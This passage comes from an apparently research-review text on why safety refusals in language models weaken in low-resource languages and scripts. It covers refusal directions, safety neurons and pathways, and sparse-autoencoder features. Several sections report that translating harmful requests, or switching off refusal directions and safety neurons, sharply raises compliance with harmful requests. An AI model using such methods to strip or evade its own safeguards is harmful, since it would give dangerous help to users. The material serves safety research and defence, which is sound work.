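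Real vectors have thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the idea. Suppose harmless English requests average (1, 1) and harmful ones average (5, 4). The refusal direction is the difference between these averages, (4, 3). Dividing it by its length, 5, gives (0.8, 0.6), so a request at (x, y) has a score of 0.8x + 0.6y along this direction. Harmless requests score 1.4 on average and harmful ones 6.4. Suppose the model refuses whenever the score is above 4.

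In another language, harmless requests might still average (1, 1) but harmful ones only (3, 2.5). The difference, (2, 1.5), points in the same direction as in English but is half as long. Harmful requests score 3.9 on average, so the model answers many of them. The model could also answer many harmful requests in a language where the two groups are as far apart as in English but every score is 2.5 lower. Harmful requests would again average 3.9, and harmless ones would average −1.1.

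Adding 2.5 to every score would bring the harmful average back to 6.4 in both languages. In the language where the scores had only shifted, the harmless average would return to 1.4 and the model would behave as it does in English. In the language where the groups had moved closer together, the harmless average would rise to 3.9 and the model would start to refuse many harmless requests too.

### Nearly parallel directions

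Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, compared refusal directions across 14 languages, which use seven writing systems. They used Google Translate to turn English requests into the other 13 languages. The resulting dataset, PolyRefuse, has 572 harmful test requests per language. They translated the models' responses back into English and used an automatic judge to classify each as a refusal or not. The table shows compliance rates for seven of the languages. The compliance rate is the percentage of harmful requests that a model answered instead of refusing.

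| Language | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.9 | 9.6 | 0.4 |
| German | 3.5 | 13.5 | 1.4 |
| Dutch | 3.0 | 16.1 | 1.7 |
| Russian | 3.8 | 9.6 | 2.6 |
| Arabic | 6.1 | 16.3 | 3.8 |
| Korean | 29.2 | 23.4 | 7.9 |
| Yoruba | 82.9 | 74.0 | 56.6 |

Qwen complied as often in Russian as in English, and more often in Dutch, so a different alphabet doesn't by itself stop refusals from transferring. All three models complied by far the most often in Yoruba, a West African language written in Latin letters.

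Wang and colleagues calculated a refusal direction for each language and measured the angles between these directions. The directions were almost parallel near the layer where each most influenced refusals. Directions from German, Chinese and Thai also influenced refusals in the other languages about as much as the English one did. Adding the English direction to Gemma's activations reduced compliance to zero in most languages, and from nearly 60% to 28% in Yoruba.

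If the languages share a direction, refusals must fail for some other reason. Wang and colleagues argue that models separate harmful from harmless requests poorly outside English. They measured separation with the silhouette score. For a single request, let a be its average distance from the other requests in its own group and b its average distance from those in the other group. Its score is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b),

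and the average over all requests is close to 1 when the groups are compact and far apart, and close to 0 when they overlap.

English had the highest silhouette score in all three models, but the other scores don't fit the explanation well. In Llama, the score was 0.50 in English, 0.32 in Yoruba and 0.22 in German, yet the model complied with 82.9% of harmful requests in Yoruba and only 3.5% in German. Yoruba also scored above German in Qwen. Wang and colleagues respond that the harmful Yoruba requests form a compact group, which raises the score even though the group is not far from the harmless one. This is possible, but then the score can't show which languages are at risk.

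Comparing requests within a language supports their explanation better. The vectors for harmful requests that models answered lay between those for harmless requests and those for refused ones. When the researchers moved these vectors towards the refused group, compliance fell from 100% to 25% or less in German, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Thai and Chinese.

### Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik

Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language in PolyRefuse, so its results might not hold for other low-resource languages. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, added three more: Belarusian, a Slavic language closely related to Russian; Bashkir, a Turkic language of Russia with many Russian loanwords; and Tajik, a variety of Persian written in Cyrillic. Ivanova repeated the method of Wang and colleagues on Qwen2.5-14B. The resource class in the table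 is a standard rating, from 0 to 5, of how much text and how many language tools exist for a language.

| Language | Script | Resource class | Compliance (%) | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Latin | 5 | 4.9 | 0.356 |
| Belarusian | Cyrillic | 3 | 24.7 | 0.169 |
| Yoruba | Latin | 2 | 61.5 | 0.085 |
| Bashkir | Cyrillic | 1 | 87.9 | 0.046 |
| Tajik | Cyrillic | 1 | 92.0 | 0.065 |

Separation follows compliance much more closely here than in the earlier study, with only Bashkir and Tajik out of order. The number of speakers matters little. The model refused far more often in Belarusian, which has about 5 million native speakers, than in Yoruba, which has about 47 million.

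Adding the English direction made the model refuse more in all three new languages. Compliance fell from 0.24 to 0.01 in Belarusian, from 0.88 to 0.41 in Bashkir and from 0.92 to 0.43 in Tajik. As a share of the original rate, the reductions are

- Belarusian: (0.24 − 0.01) / 0.24 = 96%
- Bashkir: (0.88 − 0.41) / 0.88 = 53%
- Tajik: (0.92 − 0.43) / 0.92 = 53%

The English direction stopped the same proportion of harmful answers in Tajik as in Bashkir, about half, although Ivanova describes the effect as weakest in Tajik. With 572 requests, this means the model still answered about 235 in Bashkir and 246 in Tajik, compared with about six in Belarusian. These figures cover only harmful requests, so they don't show whether the model also began to refuse harmless ones.

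The Belarusian direction was close to the English one, but the Bashkir direction was almost exactly perpendicular to it at layer 30, where Ivanova took the English direction. The Bashkir direction was closest to the English one around layers 35 to 40, and the Tajik direction around layers 20 to 25. The model may therefore compute a signal like the English one in Bashkir and Tajik, but at layers where it has less effect on the answer.

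Suppressing the direction calculated from Tajik raised compliance in English from 5% to 33% and in Belarusian from about 25% to 72%. Ivanova's conclusion that directions calculated from Bashkir and Tajik don't reliably affect refusals in any language is therefore too strong for Tajik. The difference between harmful and harmless Tajik requests must contain part of the signal that the model uses to refuse in other languages, even though that signal rarely leads to refusals in Tajik.

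### One alphabet, three outcomes

Ivanova does not compare the languages by script, so this comparison is inferred from the published figures. Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik all use Cyrillic, but their compliance rates range from 25% to 92%. Yoruba shares an alphabet with English, yet its compliance rate was much higher than Belarusian's. Russian also uses Cyrillic, and a smaller Qwen model refused as often in Russian as in English. If a common script were enough, refusals should have carried over from Russian to Bashkir and Tajik.

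The amount of training data fits the results best, since ranking the five languages by resource class gives the same order as ranking them by compliance, apart from the tie between Bashkir and Tajik. But five languages is a small sample, and Belarusian, unlike the other two Cyrillic languages, also shares much of its vocabulary and grammar with Russian. The tokens Belarusian and Russian share therefore often mean the same thing, and this kind of overlap helped most in the bilingual models of Kallini and colleagues. The model could treat many Belarusian requests almost as if they were Russian. Bashkir's loanwords also give it some tokens that mean the same in Russian, but apparently not enough to produce refusals.

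Tajik is the most informative case, because speakers of Tajik and Iranian Persian can largely understand each other, but Iranians write Persian in a form of the Arabic script. In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) extended PolyRefuse to 23 languages and found that Qwen2.5-7B refused 67.0% of harmful requests in Persian and 86.4% in Russian. The larger Qwen model that Ivanova tested refused only 8% in Tajik.

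A difference in script may therefore keep a model from applying what it learned in a large language to a small related one. Belarusian and Russian are written similarly, while Tajik and Persian share almost no tokens. Serbian shows that a model can represent text in two alphabets similarly when it has seen enough of both, but Tajik has much less text than Persian. That difference in data could also explain the whole result by itself. To separate these causes, researchers could convert the Tajik requests into Persian script and see whether the model refuses more of them. The conversion would need care because Persian spelling usually leaves out short vowels.

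Translation quality probably explains less. Ivanova, who knows Russian, Turkish and Persian but is not a native speaker of any of them, used Google's translation service and relied on that knowledge to check the results. The checks were weakest for Bashkir. If bad translations had caused most of the failures, Bashkir should have had the highest compliance rate, but the rate was slightly higher in Tajik, for which knowing Persian made the checks more reliable.

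A bigger concern is that the judge counts every answer that is not a refusal as compliance, even an irrelevant one from a model that misunderstood the request. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) found that four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters could recover the goal of 99.2% of English requests, but only 10.0% to 48.4% in four lower-resource languages. The same models gave harmful answers in 64.3% of English cases and 52.7% of cases in those languages. When judged by harmful answers instead of refusals, the lower-resource languages looked safer than English, partly because the models understood less. Some of the answers counted as compliant in Bashkir and Tajik were probably useless too.

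Misunderstanding can also produce refusals. Aziz and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B refused 43.5% of harmful requests in Yoruba and 39.8% of harmless ones, so it hardly distinguished between them. Yoruba's position between Belarusian and Bashkir may partly reflect a tendency to refuse Yoruba requests in general. The measured refusal rate also depends on the choice of judge. Wang and colleagues counted the same model as refusing only 26% of harmful Yoruba requests from the same collection.

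### Recognising harm and acting on it

A model that answers a harmful request may have failed to recognise it as harmful, or may have recognised it and still not refused. Aziz and colleagues tried to distinguish these failures in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. On average, the three models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in ten high-resource languages and 43.9% in six low-resource ones: Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba.

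They calculated one direction from the ten high-resource languages together and scored requests in every language along it. They measured how well the scores separated harmful from harmless requests using the AUC, the probability that a random harmful request scores higher than a random harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation. Most languages had an AUC above 0.85, including several in which a model refused fewer than a quarter of harmful requests. Harmful requests in low-resource languages did score lower than those in high-resource languages, much like the toy language whose scores had all shifted down.

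This need not contradict the low silhouette scores in Bashkir and Tajik. The silhouette score depends on distances over all of a vector's dimensions, most of which are unrelated to harm, so two groups can score low because they overlap in thousands of dimensions and still differ clearly along one.

If the scores have mainly shifted, adding the right amount of the direction should restore refusals. Aziz and colleagues found that it often did, but that low-resource languages needed more of it than high-resource ones. Part of the difference between Belarusian and the other two languages in Ivanova's experiment could therefore be due to the languages needing different amounts.

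Adding more of the refusal direction can make a model refuse everything. *Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages* applies the English refusal direction to African languages without retraining. On a scale where 1 means that the model refuses all harmless requests, Mistral and Qwen scored below 0.08, but Llama-3-8B scored 1.00. Aziz and colleagues avoided most of this problem by strengthening the direction only when a simple classifier labelled a request as harmful. They adjusted the classifier for each language with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples. In the six low-resource languages, refusals of harmful requests rose from 43.9% to 67.2%, while refusals of harmless ones rose from 9.9% to 12.7%.

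The main cause of the remaining failures differed between models. In Qwen, the classifier had correctly labelled 68% of the failed requests as harmful, but the model answered them even with the refusal direction added. In Gemma, the classifier had missed 94% of the failed requests. Examples from one low-resource language often helped the classifier in another, and Aziz and colleagues found no stable pattern by script or language family. They caution that six languages are too few to rule out such a pattern.

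Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, argue that the high AUC values are misleading because the harmless requests were too easy to tell from the harmful ones. PolyRefuse takes its harmless requests from a collection of ordinary instructions, which differ from the harmful ones in topic and wording. A classifier could separate the two by detecting alarming words, without representing harm. Balani and Panda therefore also used XSTest, which contains harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer program.

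The paper trained a classifier on English activations from Qwen2.5-7B and tested it on translations of the requests. The table gives the classifier's AUC in some of the languages and, where the paper reports it, the average number of tokens per English word.

| Language | Easy harmless requests | Harmless requests that sound dangerous | Tokens per English word |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 | |
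| Mandarin | 0.999 | 0.964 | 1.07 |
| Arabic | 1.000 | 0.961 | |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 | 5.34 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 | 8.19 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 | |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 | 5.16 |

The classifier was almost perfectly accurate on the easy requests in every language. On the difficult ones, it remained accurate in the languages with more data but was barely better than guessing in Amharic. Results were similar for Aya Expanse, a model from a different developer. Script is again a poor predictor of the loss in accuracy, which was as large in Swahili, which uses the Latin alphabet, as in Telugu, which has its own script.

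Translation errors don't explain the pattern well. Balani and Panda translated the requests back into English and measured how closely they matched the originals. Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese matched about equally well, but AUC fell by 0.208 in Telugu, 0.039 in Arabic and 0.019 in Vietnamese. Tokenization may have contributed, since AUC tended to fall more in languages whose words the tokenizer splits into more pieces. Controlling for this removed roughly half of the relationship between the fall in AUC and resource level. However, Hindi takes about as many tokens as Amharic, and its AUC fell by only 0.069. Nine languages besides English are too few to separate the effects of tokenization and training data.

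XSTest supplied both the harmless and the harmful requests for the difficult condition, so part of the fall could come from the different kind of harmful request. The objection is still serious for all the PolyRefuse studies, because a model that recognises only the most obvious cases in Amharic doesn't represent harm as well as it does in English. The signal that Aziz and colleagues found could be real and useful for restoring refusals, but too crude to tell a dangerous question from one that only sounds dangerous.

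### Literal and adapted requests

All these studies used translations of English requests. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* compared two versions of each request in Twi, Hausa, Swahili and Amharic. Native speakers first corrected a machine translation, then rewrote it to suit local usage and culture while keeping the harmful intent. Some changes were tiny. A Swahili question about opening a fake bank account used *bandia* for "fake" in the literal version and *feki*, a loanword from English, in the adapted one. Llama refused both versions.

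To measure how much of the English signal remained in another language, the researchers calculated

retained signal = (r_en · r_lang) / (r_en · r_en) × 100%,

where r_en is the English refusal direction and r_lang is the difference between harmful and harmless requests in the other language. The toy language with the half-length direction would score 50%. The one whose scores had only shifted would score 100%, because the shift cancels out in the subtraction. A negative figure means that harmful requests lie further than harmless ones from the English harmful region. The table gives the percentages at layer 16, with the literal version first and the adapted one second.

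| Language | Mistral | Llama | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twi | 3.7 / 2.4 | 5.8 / 4.9 | 8.6 / 6.6 |
| Hausa | −0.6 / −2.9 | −1.6 / −3.7 | 1.0 / −2.2 |
| Swahili | −7.4 / −7.7 | 27.3 / 27.7 | −1.1 / −2.3 |
| Amharic | 2.1 / 1.9 | −7.4 / −7.6 | −1.2 / 0.5 |

Cultural adaptation lowered the figure in 10 of the 12 cases, but never by more than about three percentage points. Almost all of the loss came from literal translation. Adaptation did not clearly make the models less likely to refuse either, since the average probability of a standard refusal phrase was 1.05% for literal requests and 1.15% for adapted ones. These probabilities seem too low to reflect how often the models actually refuse. Aziz and colleagues, who used a judge to read the answers, found that Llama-3.1-8B refused 38.6% of harmful requests in Swahili, though their requests were different.

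The retained signal is probably too low as well, because the harmless requests came from different collections in different languages. The Twi ones came from a set of English–Twi translations, and the English ones from a set of safety prompts. The difference between the harmful and harmless averages therefore reflects the kind of text as well as harm. Aziz and colleagues translated the same harmless requests into every language, and in the same Llama and Qwen models they found separation far above chance in both Swahili and Amharic. The problem also affects the comparison of literal and adapted requests. The directions for literal and adapted requests were nearly parallel in every language, but both came from subtracting the same harmless average, which would make them look alike even if the requests had little in common.

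The researchers suggest that models understand these requests but fail to connect them with refusal. They cite Mistral's reply to a Swahili request for help selling stolen goods as an example of clear understanding. But in a note beside the example, they write that Mistral failed to understand the literal version and only partly understood the adapted one. In Amharic, the tokenizer broke words into so many fragments that some answers contained no real words, so the activations may be weak evidence about safety in that language.

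Comparing Hausa with Swahili avoids some of these problems because both use Latin letters and their harmless requests came from the same collection. In Llama, Swahili retained 27.3% of the English signal with literal requests, while Hausa retained none. The alphabet can't explain this gap, and neither can a fixed difference between the languages, because Swahili had no such advantage in Mistral or Qwen. A plausible cause is that the developers included different amounts of Swahili in training.

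## Neurons and pathways that carry safety between languages

The refusal direction summarises how a model's activations differ between harmful and harmless requests, but it doesn't identify the parts of the model that produce that difference. In 2026, several research groups looked for those parts among the model's neurons. A neuron that supports refusals in both English and Bengali could carry the effects of English safety training to Bengali, even though the languages have different scripts. Developers could also train only such neurons.

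### Observing a neuron and switching it off

A neuron that is active whenever a model refuses a harmful request in Swahili may help cause the refusal, but it might only respond to the Swahili word for "weapon", or become active because the model has already begun to refuse. Observation can't separate these cases, so researchers switch the neuron off, or hold it at its usual level for harmless requests, and count how often the model still refuses. If refusals become rarer, the neuron contributed to them, but if nothing changes, the neuron may be irrelevant or other neurons may have compensated.

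Researchers also switch off an equal number of random neurons as a control. They need to check the model's language ability too, because switching off a neuron that the model needs to understand Swahili would change how it handles harmful requests in Swahili.

### Selecting neurons and pathways

Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Transfers Safety?*, searched the attention sublayers for safety neurons. They used 802 harmful requests with refusals and 1,000 harmless requests with normal answers, translated into each language. For each language, they ranked neurons by how much the model's output changed without them. A language's safety neurons were those in the top 3% of their layer for harmful requests but not for harmless ones. Those that were also safety neurons in English were called shared safety neurons, and they made up less than 0.3% of all neurons.

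In *Who Bridges Safety?*, Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026) objected that a list of separate neurons doesn't show how a safety signal passes through the model. They used a similar subtraction to select neurons in the feed-forward sublayers, which process each position separately. They then linked neurons in neighbouring layers if the two tended to be active together on harmful requests, or if changing the first affected the second more than changing a random neuron did. They called the linked neurons safety pathways and looked for pathways that English shared with nine other languages.

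The table shows how switching these parts off changes compliance rates on AdvBench-x, a set of harmful requests in many languages. The figures are percentages averaged over languages, and only the first two rows include English.

| Parts switched off | Model | Before | Random parts off | Selected parts off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All safety neurons | Qwen3-8B | 15.6 | 15.4 | 41.5 |
| All safety neurons | Llama-3.1-8B | 30.2 | 31.5 | 67.0 |
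| Shared safety neurons | Qwen3-8B | 18.1 | 18.4 | 27.6 |
| Shared safety neurons | Llama-3.1-8B | 34.3 | 34.4 | 40.7 |
| All safety pathways | Qwen3-8B | 32.5 | 32.7 | 82.7 |
| All safety pathways | Llama-3.1-8B | 31.4 | 34.3 | 60.3 |
| Shared safety pathways | Qwen3-8B | 32.5 | 32.3 | 91.7 |
| Shared safety pathways | Llama-3.1-8B | 31.4 | 31.2 | 52.7 |

Switching off random parts made little difference, so the selected ones clearly contribute to refusals. It is less clear that the shared neurons are the main link between languages. Switching off the shared neurons raised Llama's compliance rate by 6 points, compared with 37 points for all the safety neurons. Zhang and colleagues describe the two effects as comparable, but the figures suggest that refusals in other languages also depend heavily on neurons outside the English list.

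The shared pathways had a much larger effect. In Qwen, switching them off did more damage than switching off the full pathways that contain them, possibly because the larger intervention also made the model less able to write a usable answer to a harmful request.

The two studies examined the same two models but found safety parts in different components. Disabling either set of parts weakened refusals, so neither set can be the only one that supports them.

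### More sharing, safer languages

Miao and colleagues found that languages sharing more pathways with English had lower compliance rates to begin with and lost more of their safety when the researchers switched the shared pathways off. Both results would be expected if English safety training reached other languages through these pathways. But the amount of training data could also explain them, because languages with more data probably share more with English inside the model and have better refusals. Nine languages are too few to separate the two explanations.

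Zhang and colleagues report a similar pattern for neurons, but their figures cast some doubt on it. Averaged over three models, 94.7% of the neurons listed for harmless requests in English were also listed for harmful ones, compared with 91.0% in Bengali. If both lists contain 3% of the neurons, as the selection rule implies, removing the shared neurons leaves 5.3% of each list in English and 9.0% in Bengali. The models would then have about 1.7 times as many safety neurons for Bengali as for English, although they are far less safe in Bengali.

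The choice of threshold also affects which parts of a model count as safety parts. Miao and colleagues varied four of their thresholds in Qwen but not the 3% cut-off. When they raised the threshold for how specific a link must be to harmful requests, only 41% of the original pathway remained. Switching off this smaller pathway produced a compliance rate of 77.2%, compared with 79.4% for the original. The overall effect is therefore robust, but more than half of the links contributed almost nothing to it. A count of shared pathways may include many such links.

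### Training only the safety parts

Both groups then trained only the parts they had selected for English, using harmful requests and refusals in English and their translations into the other languages. Zhang and colleagues changed about 0.5% of each model's parameters. In Llama, compliance on AdvBench-x fell from 30.4% to 0.4% in Korean and from 72.9% to 0.6% in Bengali. Miao and colleagues changed between 0.46% and 0.71% of the parameters, and compliance in the same model fell from 40.1% to 2.1% in Bengali and from 48.6% to 1.4% in Swahili.

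The two studies used the same benchmark and the same judge, GPT-4o, yet their starting rates for Llama in Bengali differ by more than 30 points, so small differences between methods mean little. It is also not entirely clear which neurons Zhang and colleagues trained. Llama's attention matrices hold about a sixth of its parameters, so training 0.51% of the model would cover roughly 3% of those matrices' parameters. That is the size of the list before subtraction, which suggests that the training may have included many neurons that also matter for harmless requests.

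The training data included the other languages, so these gains don't show transfer from English. Zhang and colleagues left out the translations to test how much the English examples contributed, and trained random neurons instead to test how much the original neurons contributed. The table gives average compliance rates (per cent) on a second benchmark, MultiJail.

| Model | Before | Safety neurons, English examples | Random neurons, all languages | Safety neurons, all languages |
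|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 10.9 | 23.5 | 5.1 | 1.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 19.9 | 21.7 | 19.5 | 8.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 31.5 | 11.0 | 13.1 | 2.2 |

English examples alone helped Llama considerably but made Gemma and Qwen worse. Randomly chosen neurons produced more than 60% of the improvement in Gemma and Llama, but almost none in Qwen. The choice of neurons matters, but in Gemma and Llama much of the improvement came from the translated examples.

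It is unclear from the study of pathways whether English-only training helps. Training on English examples alone reduced Gemma's average compliance on MultiJail from 12.3% to 3.9%, whereas Zhang and colleagues' training of neurons in that model had the opposite effect. Qwen's rate appears to have risen from 15.2% to 23.4%, but the starting figure is doubtful, because the same paper elsewhere reports averages for the untrained model of 28.1% over twelve languages and 43.9% over languages other than English. If the true starting rate was closer to these figures, English-only training may have made Qwen safer too.

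Miao and colleagues offer a mathematical reason why English training may not transfer even through shared parts. Let g_en be the gradient of the loss on English safety examples and g_other the gradient for another language, both restricted to the shared pathway. After a small training step, the loss in the other language changes by approximately

ΔL = −η ( g_other · g_en + α‖g_other‖² ),

where η is the size of the step and α is the weight given to examples in the other language. The first term is transfer from English, and the second is the effect of training in the other language directly. With English examples alone, α is 0. The model then becomes safer in the other language only if the two gradients point in broadly similar directions. If they are perpendicular, English training has no effect there, and if they conflict, it makes the model less safe.

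The formula makes the strongly simplifying assumption that parameters outside a language's own pathway hardly affect its safety. The researchers also tested the formula indirectly, by comparing how neurons' activations differ between harmful and harmless requests instead of comparing gradients. These differences were more alike between English and the other languages on the shared pathways than on random ones, and languages with more training data were generally closer to English.

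The best evidence of transfer comes from leaving one language out of the training data and testing the model in it. Zhang and colleagues did this with Llama in five languages. In Bengali, compliance fell from 65.7% to 12.8% on one benchmark and from 72.9% to 15.2% on the other. The table reporting these results appears to swap the benchmark names, but this doesn't affect the conclusion. When Miao and colleagues repeated the test with Gemma in five languages, average compliance on MultiJail fell from 10.1% to 3.9%. Safety training can evidently work in a language absent from its data, but in both tests the data included several other languages as well as English. When Bengali was left out, for example, the data still included Nepali, a related language that could have helped.

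Liang, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing*, strengthened English safety neurons without further training. This made the model safer in several languages, but by very different amounts. Low-resource languages shared fewer safety neurons with English and with each other than high-resource languages did. Liang and colleagues suggest that strengthening English neurons does little for a language whose harmful requests activate a different set. They therefore calculated a small change to the weights that makes harmful requests in other languages activate the English safety neurons more like harmful English requests do.

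### Safety or language ability?

If a model complies with more harmful requests after its safety neurons are switched off, that is some evidence that it can still use the language. GPT-4o counted an answer as compliant only if it fulfilled the harmful request, so a model that could no longer use Korean should have had a low compliance rate. However, Zhang and colleagues tested general ability only after training the safety neurons, not after switching them off.

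Shi, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models*, made the missing comparison in Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that accepts images as well as text. They selected feed-forward neurons in ten languages by a similar subtraction. For requests whose danger lay mainly in the text, switching these neurons off raised the share of unsafe answers from 19.6% to 58.4%, while switching off random neurons raised it to 20.7%. Accuracy on a multilingual mathematics test was 69.2% after either change, slightly higher than in the original model. The selected neurons therefore seem to matter much more for safety than for understanding languages in general. However, mathematics is a narrow test of language ability, and none of the ten languages in the safety test had as little data as Nepali or Yoruba.

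In the pathway study, Miao and colleagues also tested safety neurons outside the pathways, matched to the pathway neurons for importance and activity, because a random neuron may be unimportant for any task. Switching off the pathway neurons in Qwen raised compliance by 61.1% on AdvBench-x and 36.4% on MultiJail. Switching off the matched neurons raised it by only 9.3% on AdvBench-x and hardly at all on MultiJail. This supports the idea that links between neurons matter, although the two groups may still differ in ways that the matching missed.

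Translation is a problem for all these studies. Zhang and colleagues argue that translated requests keep the meaning constant, so differences must come from the language. But translations also preserve English topics, phrasing and stock refusals, so the languages may appear to share more safety neurons than they would if native speakers had written the requests. The harmless requests cause the same problem that Balani and Panda found with the refusal direction. Many of them are ordinary tasks, so a selected neuron might respond to alarming words rather than to harm.

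After training, the models could usually tell the two apart. Shi and colleagues' trained model still answered 98% of the harmless but dangerous-sounding requests in XSTest. Training the safety pathways raised Qwen's refusal rate on that test from 1.6% to 5.6%, while the rates for Gemma and Llama fell.

Automatic judges are also least reliable in the languages with the weakest safety. Miao and colleagues compared judgments from two models, GPT-4o and Llama-Guard-3. The judgments matched for 97% of answers in English but only 67% in Bengali, 66% in Nepali and 65% in Swahili. Human reviewers agreed with GPT-4o on more than 86% of answers on average across ten languages.

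### Safety features in the late layers

Even if some safety neurons are shared, the step from recognising harm to refusing may differ between languages. Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026) examined this in *When Safety Speaks a Language*, using sparse autoencoders in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. They asked the models thousands of potentially harmful questions in eight languages. At every layer, they found the five features that best predicted a harmful answer, the five that best predicted a harmless one, and the five that best identified the language of the question.

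In the early layers, languages shared almost none of these safety features. They shared the most in the middle layers of Llama and Gemma and in the late layers of Qwen. Features in the last third of the layers were mostly the best at predicting whether an answer would be harmful. There, English shared fewer safety features with other languages than any other language did. Its highest average Jaccard similarity with another language was 0.03 in Llama, 0.04 in Gemma and 0.13 in Qwen. Two lists of five features with one in common have a similarity of 1/9, or 0.11, so in Llama and Gemma English typically shared none of its five.

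This could limit transfer even when the model represents meaning the same way in every language. Suppose English and Hindi requests for help with fraud activate the same fraud features in the middle layers, but English refusals depend on late features that the model doesn't use in Hindi. Safety training could then strengthen those late features without affecting Hindi answers, and the model would understand the Hindi request but still comply. The heads that select the output script also have their main effect in late layers, so the choice to refuse may happen close to the components that produce a particular language.

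This may be compatible with the finding that refusal directions in different languages are nearly parallel, because a direction combines many features, and two directions can be similar even if their five most informative features differ. Refusal directions also come from comparing harmful with harmless requests, while Upadhyaya and Sikdar compared harmful with harmless answers. Part of the isolation of English may also be statistical, since the choice of the best five features is less reliable when there are fewer harmful answers. On MultiJail, for example, Llama gave harmful answers to 12% of English requests and to between 21% and 29% of requests in Arabic, Vietnamese and Chinese.

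Upadhyaya and Sikdar also compared safety features with language features. They counted shared features and measured the angles between features, since two different features can push a model's activations in similar directions. In the late layers of Llama and Qwen, the features for harmful answers were closely aligned with those for the language of the question, which the researchers call entanglement. In Gemma the two were mostly separate, so training a model in several languages doesn't always produce entanglement.

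Because safety features were entangled with language features, changing them could also change the language of the answers. Suppressing the features for harmful answers in Hindi reduced such answers from 27.2% to 8.2% in Llama and from 50.9% to 19.6% in Qwen, but both models also drifted away from Hindi. Gemma stayed in Hindi, but its harmful answers fell only from 10.9% to 7.5%. Replacing Vietnamese safety features in Qwen with Chinese ones reduced the share of lines in Vietnamese by 61 percentage points. When the researchers instead chose safety features with little connection to either language, the answers stayed in Vietnamese but became only slightly safer.

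Some of the apparent safety gains may come from damage to the model, because the judges counted incoherent answers as safe. The change of language is harder to dismiss. Strengthening a model's safety in one language could change how it writes in that language, and a test that counts only harmful answers would miss this.

### Results by script

None of these papers groups its results by script, but some of their tables allow a rough comparison. Shi and colleagues give results for five non-English languages written in the Latin alphabet (Finnish, French, German, Norwegian and Spanish) and four written in other scripts (Arabic, Chinese, Japanese and Russian). The table shows each group's average percentage of unsafe answers to requests whose danger lay mainly in an image, before and after training the safety neurons in all ten languages.

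| Model | Latin, before | Latin, after | Other scripts, before | Other scripts, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 21.0 | 3.7 | 27.4 | 4.4 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 26.1 | 8.7 | 15.3 | 3.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 30.6 | 9.4 | 35.0 | 3.2 |

Before training, two of the models were less safe in languages with non-Latin scripts than in those with the Latin alphabet, and the third was safer. For requests whose danger lay in the text, only Llama was less safe in non-Latin scripts. In all three models, training reduced unsafe answers by at least as large a proportion in non-Latin scripts as in the Latin alphabet. Sharing an alphabet with English therefore gave no consistent advantage.

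Shi and colleagues found that French, Spanish and German shared about 55% to 60% of their safety neurons, compared with 30% to 40% for Chinese and Indo-European languages. German safety neurons also improved safety in French and Spanish more than Chinese ones did. But German, unlike Chinese, shares both a script and a language family with French and Spanish, so either could explain the results.

In the late layers of Qwen, Upadhyaya and Sikdar found that features for harmful answers were most similar between Arabic and Russian (0.52), which are unrelated and use different scripts. For harmless answers, Vietnamese features were almost as similar to Chinese features (0.56) as to those of Indonesian (0.60), which, like Vietnamese, uses the Latin alphabet. English and German features had little in common, although the languages are closely related and use the same alphabet.

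Languages left out of training show no stable pattern by script either. When Zhang and colleagues tested Llama, compliance fell most in Afrikaans, by 89% of its original rate on one benchmark, compared with 86% in Korean and 76% in Nepali. When Miao and colleagues tested Gemma on MultiJail, Afrikaans improved least, by 36%, while Korean improved by 81% and Nepali by 79%.

Weight editing by Liang and colleagues seemed to reduce unsafe answers more in languages written in the Latin alphabet, but only in some models. In Llama-3.2-1B, unsafe answers to 313 requests fell from 31 to 4 in Vietnamese and from 179 to 144 in Bengali, but rose from 109 to 115 in Hebrew. In Qwen2.5-7B, they fell by half in Hebrew, and by a slightly larger proportion in Japanese than in Vietnamese. These comparisons are between different languages, so the amount of training data and how closely the languages are related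 vary along with the script.

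## Refusals and risk judgments in native and romanized text

Researchers can look for safety neurons and refusal directions only in models whose weights are public. Most people use commercial models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini, and outside researchers can see only the answers these models give. With enough answers, researchers can still estimate why a model fails in a particular language. Millions of people in South Asia type their own languages in Latin letters, so researchers can also isolate the effect of script by giving a model the same request in native script and in Latin letters.

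### Separating the causes of an unsafe answer

Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, tested 16 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek on MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful requests in English, Chinese, Arabic, Bengali, Thai, Korean, Vietnamese, Italian, Swahili and Javanese. They ran most of the models at four levels of randomness in word choice, which gave 61 configurations. Each configuration answered every request ten times in every language, and GPT-5.2 graded the resulting 1.9 million or so responses. Many of the models were small, cheap versions, such as GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5.

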